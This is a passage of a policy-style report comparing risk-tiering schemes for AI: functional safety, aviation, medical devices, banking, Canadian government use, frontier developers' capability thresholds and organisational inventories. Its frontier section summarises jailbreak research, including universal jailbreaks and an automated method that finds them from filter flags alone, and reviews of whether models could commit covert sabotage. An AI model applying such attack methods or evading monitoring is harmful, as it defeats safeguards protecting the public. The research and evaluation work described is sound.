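- At usage level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system, as in the emergency brake.
- At level B, engineers use the AI to develop such a system, for example to generate its code.
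- At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for instance by making it intervene more often.
- At level D, the AI is so well separated that it cannot affect the safety function.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes according to how well engineers can verify it. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I, which could include a small decision tree that a person can read. Class II needs additional methods, such as tests of robustness and of how the model performs in new surroundings, and engineers can identify which methods would be sufficient. Class III covers technology for which engineers can't identify sufficient methods. A deep network inside an emergency brake would be at usage level A and, at best, in Class II. TS 22440, a series of technical specifications from the same committee, builds on the report in three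 parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples.

The report's main suggestions include supervising the AI with a conventional component, as the limiter does with the braking network. This avoids having to prove that the network almost never fails. It works well when a simple rule can recognise the dangerous output, but no simple rule can detect that the network has overlooked a pedestrian. The same limitation applies to the hospital group's X-ray triage tool. Ordinary software could limit the harm from a missed collapsed lung by making sure that a radiologist reads every scan within four hours, whatever priority the tool gives it, but the software could not find the collapsed lung.

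### How much the AI does by itself

Aviation also has numerical targets. On large aeroplanes, for example, a failure that would cause a catastrophe may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds a measure of how much work the system takes over from people. In a 2026 paper for the UN's aviation organisation, EASA distinguishes four broad levels "based on the relationship between the AI-based system and the human end user". A Level 0 system only supplies information that does not involve a decision. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 the two work as a team. Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may supervise from a distance or not be present. EASA extends its technical guidance to Level 3 in the proposed third issue of its Concept Paper.

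EASA applies more requirements as the AI level rises. Slides it presented in November 2025 mark some objectives as applying from Level 1 and others only from Level 2. The agency also scales its guidance to how critical the component is. Under its machine learning guidance, developers must show separately that a model is stable, meaning that small changes in normal inputs do not change its output much, and that it copes with adverse conditions. Other schemes tend to merge these two kinds of evidence.

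Autonomy is worth measuring because a pilot who checks each suggestion can catch errors that an automatic system would act on. But a Level 1 assistant can be as dangerous as a Level 3 system if pilots have learned to accept whatever it suggests. EASA's paper acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Autonomy is therefore most useful as a second measure alongside the consequences of failure, and would be misleading as the only one.

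EASA itself certifies aircraft, although approved design organisations in the industry carry out much of the checking. Its AI requirements are at an earlier stage than the rest of aviation law. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, EASA proposes general specifications that adapt the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation. A further proposal planned for 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

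### Tests written for each kind of medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes according to what it takes to make them reasonably safe and effective. General rules, such as those on manufacturing quality and labelling, are enough for Class I devices, and most of these need no review before sale. Class II devices must also meet "special controls", which are requirements specific to a type of device. Class III covers devices for which these controls would not be enough, such as many implants that keep patients alive. Manufacturers of Class III devices usually need clinical evidence.

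Most AI devices are in Class II, so the class alone is a poor guide to how robust a device must be. The special controls are much more informative. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), a digest of official notices, lists a final order on software that analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera. The order's special controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

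The hospital group's X-ray triage tool would fall under an existing US rule for software that prioritises radiological images. The rule requires enough test cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each one with a confidence interval. These include subgroups defined by how staff acquired the images, so a vendor that intended the tool for both portable and fixed scanners would need enough images from each. A vendor reading only Article 15 of the AI Act would have to work out for itself that portable scanners matter.

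The FDA also asks for more software documentation when a failure could probably kill or seriously injure someone. Manufacturers have to judge this risk before counting any protective measures, as car makers do under ISO 26262. A vendor therefore cannot submit less documentation because a radiologist will read every scan.

The FDA normally reviews Class II and III devices itself before they go on sale. This is a stronger check than a provider's own assessment, but most Class II devices only have to be "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. If the older device never faced a demanding robustness test, the comparison sets a low standard. Special controls correct this only for device types that have them, and only for conditions that someone foresaw.

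The FDA's general guidance on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked as not for implementation. It recommends what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage risk over a device's whole life. The agency aims to finish it during the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The FDA has already finalised *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), under which it can approve some later changes to a device in advance.

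Generative AI fits the scheme less well, because special controls are designed for devices that do one known thing, while a chatbot can answer questions on any illness. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risk of such devices and evaluate them before sale. One option is a "competency-based" approach, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a notice from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

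### How much a bank depends on a model

Banks have long used statistical models to approve loans and estimate losses. From 2011, US supervisors expected them to manage the risk of model errors under guidance called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

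Under the new guidance, a model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much of the business depends on the model's output, which a bank can measure, for example, by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier. The bank also considers how likely the model is to be wrong, given its complexity, assumptions and data quality.

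Suppose a bank has two models of similar complexity, one that forecasts how many customers will visit a branch and one that estimates losses on $40 billion of mortgages. The bank could treat the branch model as immaterial and only record it, monitor its performance and watch for changes in how staff use it. The mortgage model needs rigorous testing and validation. The guidance mentions out-of-time testing, which uses data from a different period than the training data. This shows whether the model still works when the economy has changed, so it is a test of natural robustness. But the guidance does not prescribe specific tests or minimum results at any level of materiality.

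The checkers mostly work inside the bank. They provide what supervisors call "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get it changed. Without that influence, even an independent test would not protect anyone. For example, the hospital group might ask a junior analyst to test its CV-screening tool, but the head of recruitment could ignore the results.

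The guidance also addresses two problems that most rules for individual products neglect. Banks should assess risk across all their models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. If five lending models use the same house-price index, an error in the index could make all five wrong at once, even if each passed its own tests. Banks should also validate models they buy, including those whose vendors keep the code secret, and keep comparing the models' outputs with actual outcomes. This advice would suit a buyer such as the hospital group better than rules written for manufacturers.

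The guidance's main weakness is that it is not enforceable. The Federal Reserve states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism, although supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, whereas the frequency now depends on the model. Banks can therefore spend less time on trivial models, but a bank that underestimates a model's importance can also neglect it for longer.

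The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It would therefore not cover a bank's version of the hospital group's customer-service agent, even if the agent handled millions of payments, and the bank would have to rely on its general risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the other two agencies, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

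The Bank of England's SS1/23, which took effect in 2024, applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Each bank assigns its models to tiers by materiality and complexity. For newer techniques, the bank can also consider how hard the model is to interpret and whether it uses unstructured data, such as text. The British rules are more explicit than the American ones about checking the tiers. They require validators who did not build the model to reassess its tier. Without this check, a team could avoid strict testing by giving its own model a low rating.

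### Canada's published questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must assess an automated system before they use it to make or support an administrative decision, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out four impact levels, from Level I, where decisions have little or no impact and their effects are usually brief and reversible, to Level IV, where the effects are often permanent. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the scheme to administrative decisions, so it would not normally cover a tool that summarises a department's meetings.

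The level comes from a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about protective measures, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for protective measures can deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

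Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 points for protective measures, just over 80% of the maximum, the system's risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and it becomes Level II. With 61 points it would get no deduction and stay at Level III. The level matters because, in the directive's 2023 text, a person must take the final decision at Level III and the department's most senior official must approve the system. A system that scores above about 88% for risk stays at Level IV even with the deduction.

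The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. If a department does not know the answer to a question, the instructions tell it to choose the option with the lowest score. Knowing less about a system can therefore lower its level, although uncertainty ought to be a reason for more caution. For example, a system might score 47 points (28%) if the department knew all the answers, but 41 points (24%) if three were unknown. It would then fall from Level II to Level I, where no outside expert has to review it.

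From Level II upwards, outside experts check both the questionnaire and the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires at least one expert at Levels II and III, and at least two independent reports at Level IV. Reviewers examine evidence that the department tested the system's robustness but do not have to repeat the tests. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use.

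The testing duties are the same at every level. A Level IV system gets more reviewers and more human involvement than a Level I system, but its department does not have to test it under a wider range of conditions. The content of the tests has improved. The 2023 text required departments to test for bias and other factors that might unfairly affect decisions. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding accuracy, and also requiring departments to record cases in which staff overrode the system, which could reveal failures that the tests missed. The government amended the directive in June 2025 and, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, strengthened testing and monitoring.

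### What several levels offer that one category does not

An organisation that designs its own tiers can borrow from all five schemes, since they address different weaknesses of a single high-risk category.

| Scheme | What sets the level | What changes in the robustness evidence | Who checks | What it does better than a single high-risk category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety (IEC 61508 and ISO 26262) | The risk reduction needed, or severity, exposure and controllability | Hardware failure targets and the rigour of software development | Assessors, who must be more independent at higher levels | Links each requirement to a specific hazard, so the most dangerous functions get the most attention |
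| Aviation (EASA, partly proposed) | How the AI and people share the work, and how serious a failure would be | The number and strictness of the objectives | EASA and approved design organisations | Adds requirements as people lose the chance to intervene |
| Medical devices (FDA) | The controls needed to make the device safe and effective | From no review before sale, to tests for each device type, to clinical evidence | Mostly the FDA | Can name the conditions that matter for a particular kind of device |
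| Banking (US guidance and SS1/23) | The model's exposure, purpose and complexity | The depth of testing, validation and monitoring | Independent experts, usually within the bank | Accounts for how much the organisation relies on a model, and for errors that several models share |
| Canadian government | The score on a questionnaire | The number of expert reviews, while testing duties stay the same | Outside experts from Level II | Publishes the scoring and the reviews, so outsiders can dispute the level |

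## How frontier AI developers tie safeguard strength to dangerous capabilities

Medical and aviation regulators know what a product is for, so they can work out how badly its failure would hurt someone. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, and one that drafts letters may also contain enough knowledge of biology to help someone grow a dangerous virus. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, therefore start from the worst things people could do with a model. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm from the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

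### From a named harm to a required safeguard

A developer starts with a specific harm and a specific kind of attacker. Suppose it worries that somebody with an undergraduate degree in biology could use its model to make a known pathogen. Such people usually fail because they lack expertise, so the developer sets the threshold at the point where the model would supply most of that expertise. It counts only the help beyond what they could get from textbooks and a search engine, which researchers call "uplift".

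The developer then tests the model with its safeguards off, because testers could otherwise mistake a refusal for inability. Testers also have to get the model to perform as well as it can. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since a better tester might get more out of the same model. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

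If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are strong enough. Under the general definition of robustness, the target is the safeguard's ability to stop the model from giving harmful help, and the modifier is attackers' attempts to get around it. The threshold determines the domain, which is the range of attackers the safeguard must withstand. If a model can help novices, its safeguards must withstand novices and small groups. A model that can replace world-class experts will also attract well-funded teams, so its safeguards must withstand them too.

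Attackers can get around a safeguard in two main ways. They can trick the model into answering, which is called a jailbreak, or they can steal the weights and run the model without filters. The most serious jailbreaks are universal, meaning one method works for almost any forbidden question.

### What the three frameworks demand

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. For each, the company separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

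| What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", and keep testing them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams cannot reliably get around the safeguards, plus precautions against opportunistic theft |
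| Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Apply protection at least as strong to more kinds of request | Safeguards that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to defeat, and security at roughly RAND level 4 |
| Carry out sabotage in places where people rely on it heavily and give it sensitive access | Report on the model's abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors it | A strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
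| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Fund ambitious security research and log all critical AI development | Safeguards that withstand state-backed attackers and malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

RAND, an American research institute, ranks the security of model weights from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

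The two right-hand columns differ most in the second row. If a model could replace rare weapons experts, its safeguards would face much stronger attackers. But Anthropic promises only to cover more topics, with protection at least as strong as before. It puts the tougher standard in its recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. For known weapons, it does expect to meet the industry standard.

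Every three to six months, Anthropic explains how it has applied the policy in a Risk Report approved by the chief executive and a designated officer. Earlier versions of the policy listed the controls required at each level. The company now finds such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks for a convincing argument instead. This lets it adopt better defences as they appear, but an argument is much harder for outsiders to check than a list.

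The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to such harm easier, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise that risk. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm, so it must also have safeguards during development. Evidence that safeguards are robust can include attacks by experts and automated tools, and bounties for members of the public who find jailbreaks. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide.

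The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the most explicit about model theft. It recommends RAND security level 2 for models that substantially help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for those that greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. It also requires a safety case for misuse, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company body must approve this safety case before general release.

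None of these versions sets a maximum success rate for attacks. "Sufficiently", "strong" and "acceptable" are about as vague as the "appropriate level" in the AI Act. The frameworks are more precise about who the attacker is, which gives testers a type of attacker to imitate.

### What the law adds

These frameworks began as voluntary promises. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws in the EU, California and New York.

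In the EU, the relevant rules are in Article 51 of the AI Act, separate from Article 15. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Both corrections are necessary because the amount of training computation is only loosely related to what a model can do. If better algorithms made training four times as efficient, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take 5 × 10²⁴ and fall below the threshold with the same abilities.

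Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including by attacking them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers, decide in advance which are acceptable, and use safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. They must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in another adequate way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, up to the same general maximum as for high-risk systems.

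California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework with thresholds and safeguards and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set a level of robustness, so a company that promises little can comply easily. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. SB 53 is most useful against a developer that quietly ignores its own promises, but the state may still be unable to enforce every promise a company makes. Anthropic, for example, addresses its legal obligations in documents separate from its scaling policy.

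### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Both are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. Because the two have the same capabilities, the difference in safeguards depends entirely on how far Anthropic trusts the user.

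When Fable's filters flag a request, most Claude applications pass it to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. This is kinder than a refusal because most flagged requests are likely to be harmless. As a rough illustration, if one biology question in 100,000 comes from somebody planning an attack, and the filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one it catches.

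This arrangement also affects ordinary customers. If the hospital group built its customer-service agent on Fable and enabled the fallback, a patient who asked what a virus test costs might trigger the biology filter and get an answer from the fallback model. The group would therefore need to test that model too.

Anthropic assigns biology levels using two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In June 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It assigned the same level to Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty, and to Mythos 5.2 in November.

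Part of the evidence for the November decision came from an exercise in which people used the model in two research scenarios, with 16 participants each. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews such documents in detail, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*:

- In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
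- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel small variations on existing work were.

The CB-2 threshold concerns replacing a rare specialist, and a model that can't distinguish workable designs from unworkable ones is a poor replacement. These results would come close to meeting the threshold if it were about making experts much faster. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have led to the opposite one. This is a fair complaint, because if nobody fixes the number in advance, each model can look only slightly better than the last until one is well past the threshold.

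The evidence is also slow to collect. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the decision on Mythos 5.1, notes that the decision depended heavily on exercises that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, at least three months before Mythos 5.1 was released.

Anthropic has adjusted its safeguards more often than it has changed its verdict on the threshold. It launched Fable 5 in June and blocked almost all biology queries, because attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. In August it cut the number of blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but still blocked virology and toxicology queries. CB-1 applied throughout, so a biologist could not have worked out from the threshold alone, in June or in September, which questions the model would answer.

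### How well the safeguards have held

Anthropic uses its first Constitutional Classifiers as the minimum standard for its filters. These classifiers are AI models trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that 183 people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. The attackers had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, but nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests.

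The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated attacks. The filters reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration in February 2025, four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

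Safeguards have improved since, but experts can still break them. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to find one in an earlier model and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. Needing seven hours of specialist work would stop most novices, but a team with millions of dollars could easily pay for it. There is therefore much better evidence that safeguards would be sufficient at CB-1 than at CB-2.

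Attackers can automate some of this work. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies et al., 2026) introduces a program that found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers using only whether the filter had flagged each attempt. The program triggered many flags along the way, so a developer has a good chance of noticing such an attack by monitoring accounts over time, but not by relying on a filter that judges each conversation separately.

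The published figures for Fable are less informative. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch, when one jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. It restored access with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure is encouraging, but it covers only this technique, and an attacker who fails can try again. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that testers had found no critical-severity jailbreak, a result that depends on how long they tried and what they counted as critical.

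A safeguard also has to be running to work. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which it had not noticed at the time, and revised upward its past assessment of the risk from known weapons. A jailbreak test would not reveal such a gap if the testers attacked a copy of the system in which the classifier worked.

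### Whether safeguards or limited abilities keep the risk low

An AI developer may have avoided catastrophe because its safeguards work or because its models cannot yet do much damage. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument about sabotage, which concerns one of the company's four thresholds. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

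The review was short and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The finding concerns a model that misbehaves by itself, so it does not show that the biology filters are useless. It also does not show that Anthropic broke a rule. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and the company's policy allows early arguments to rely heavily on such limits. This argument weakens as models become more capable. Developers then have to rely on safeguards instead, and they will have little evidence of how well those safeguards work until the models' limited abilities no longer provide protection.

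Capability is also only one part of risk. Drawing on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, Caputo and colleagues propose tiers based on expected harm, which also depends on who uses the model, what they intend and whether the safeguards hold. Suppose 100 groups a year seriously try to make a weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.01 a year. If a model without safeguards raises each group's chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected number rises to 0.1. If safeguards deny that help to 90 of the groups, it is 0.019, which is less than a fifth of the number without safeguards but still nearly double the number without the model.

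Under this approach, Fable and Mythos could fall into different tiers even though they are the same model. Developers could also see how much a better filter helps, which they cannot do with a capability threshold. The weakness is that nobody knows how many groups would attempt an attack or how likely they are to succeed. Caputo and colleagues therefore recommend numerical estimates where good data exist, as in parts of cybersecurity, and carefully described scenarios elsewhere. They recommend that developers assign the tier before training and revisit it after release. They also suggest that government institutes supply information about attackers, because AI companies are poorly placed to estimate the number of potential terrorists.

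### Who sets the thresholds, and who may move them

Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk an important political question that, without regulation, has been left to the companies. Anthropic's changes to its policy show why this worries people. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with the split between company plans and industry recommendations.

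Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons. The version it added in March 2025 covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. The current wording, revised on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the company launched Mythos 5, covers models that can functionally replace rare experts. Anthropic believed that an unprotected Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the model might well have crossed a threshold worded like the 2025 one. Anthropic says it made the May revision to track the threat more closely. That may be true, and replacing experts is arguably the better description of the danger, but outsiders will find it hard to trust a change made so close to a release.

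Anthropic's main reply is that no single company controls the total risk. It argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if its competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. It may also pause at other times. Its board approves every change to the policy, and the company publishes each change.

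The reply is persuasive against a unilateral pause, which might achieve little, but less persuasive as a reason for moving a threshold. A developer could admit that a model had crossed the threshold and explain why it was releasing the model anyway, which would give the public more accurate information. The conditions for a delay are also hard to meet, because a company in a close race will rarely have clear evidence that it is far ahead.

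The threshold for automated research poses a similar problem. Anthropic considers it crossed if, among other things, the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly one of the reasons. In July 2026 the company clarified that a steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

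This disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the Risk Report omits important information. The company's own leaders judge the first condition, so they largely decide whether outsiders must check their judgement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, can request a review in other cases. METR got extensive access without any finding that the threshold had been crossed. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's assessment of the redacted evidence.

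### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to such a model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which seems to exempt internal trials. The Act's preamble also suggests that purely internal use does not count as placing a model on the market if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights.

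Supporters of the broader reading cite Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the compute threshold, which they can know before training ends. The Code of Practice also covers the period before release.

The broader reading is convincing for a model that the company later sells in the EU, since otherwise the reference to development would have little effect. It is much weaker for a model that the company never releases, and the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on either case. SB 53 is clearer because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state. Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover some internal models, at least those that carry out large-scale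 research without human involvement.

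## Sorting an organisation's AI systems into risk tiers

Frontier developers scale their safeguards to what a model could help an attacker do. An organisation that buys AI has to compare systems with little in common, such as one that sorts X-rays and one that takes notes, and decide which should get most of its testing. It gives each system an internal tier, a risk level that determines how much robustness work the system gets and who must approve it.

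The legal category sets only the minimum tier, because a law sorts systems by type of use, mostly without regard to what an organisation has connected them to. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer service chatbots beside spam filters and computer games as applications without particular risks. That is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but the hospital group's agent can issue refunds. The US Department of Veterans Affairs classified its own call-centre voicebot more strictly, as one of 215 "high-impact" uses of AI, Government Executive (2026) reports.

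### What the standards and policies prescribe

The best-known framework in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems, estimating the likelihood and size of each possible impact, and dealing with the biggest risks first. It sets no risk tiers and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. NIST is revising the framework, partly because the White House told it in 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

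ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance. Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that gives consistent and comparable results, and clause 6.1.4 requires a separate assessment of how a system could affect individuals and society. Neither clause prescribes tiers or cut-offs. *AI governance intake process*, a vendor's guide, bases a four-tier scheme on these clauses, with automatic approval for tools such as grammar checkers. Another company could use two tiers and still obtain a certificate, so a certificate is weak evidence of how strict a company's tiers are.

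ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) offers guidance on AI risks but sets no requirements for certification. According to Nexacu's *AI risk assessment template*, it follows the general risk standard ISO 31000 clause for clause, so a hospital that already manages clinical risks under ISO 31000 can extend its existing process to AI. The OECD (2026) notes in its policy database that any organisation can customise the guidance. This makes it easy to adopt, but two hospitals could both follow it and put the same product in different tiers.

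Governments have published more definite rules for their own use of AI. Australian agencies rate each planned use for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to the government's reputation. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, a board or senior executive must govern any use with a high inherent risk. For a medium risk, the agency only has to consider governance at that level. An agency may use its own method if that method produces the same rating or a higher one. The policy does not specify an amount of testing for each rating.

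The US government has only two classes of AI system, high-impact and everything else. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), which AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) summarises, created the high-impact category. According to the National Law Review, a system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect things like people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and let people appeal, but the memorandum sets no pass mark for the tests.

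### From an inventory to a set of scores

Tiering starts with an inventory, a list of every AI system in use with its purpose, vendor and a named owner. The hospital group can find the X-ray tool in its invoices, but it also has to ask staff about free tools, such as the chatbot a ward manager uses to plan shifts. Google Cloud Community's *Risk tiering AI use case*, a post on a vendor's forum, calls such tools "shadow AI" and recommends putting the useful ones through the normal approval process.

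Accurate AI inventories are hard to keep. When the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked 20 agencies' lists for 2022, it found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of them. Two lists included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Totals also depend on what counts as an entry. NASA's rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because the agency started to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

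OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires a separate entry for every high-impact use of AI. It lets agencies certify common commercial uses, such as spelling checkers, in bulk, because a list of every one would soon be out of date.

The next step is to describe each specific use in plain language, because the same product can belong in two tiers. If the hospital's summariser garbles the notes of a budget meeting, somebody may miss a deadline. If nurses start using it for ward handovers, an allergy left out of the summary could kill a patient. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) suggests stating the problem, how the AI will help and the intended outcome. For robustness, the description should also cover where the inputs come from, what the system can do by itself, and who checks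 the output before anyone acts on it.

The group can then score the inherent risk. It might rate six factors from 1 to 5:

- Severity is the worst harm that one failure could plausibly do to a person, from inconvenience (1) to death (5).
- The number of people affected in a year runs from dozens (1) to more than 100,000 (5).
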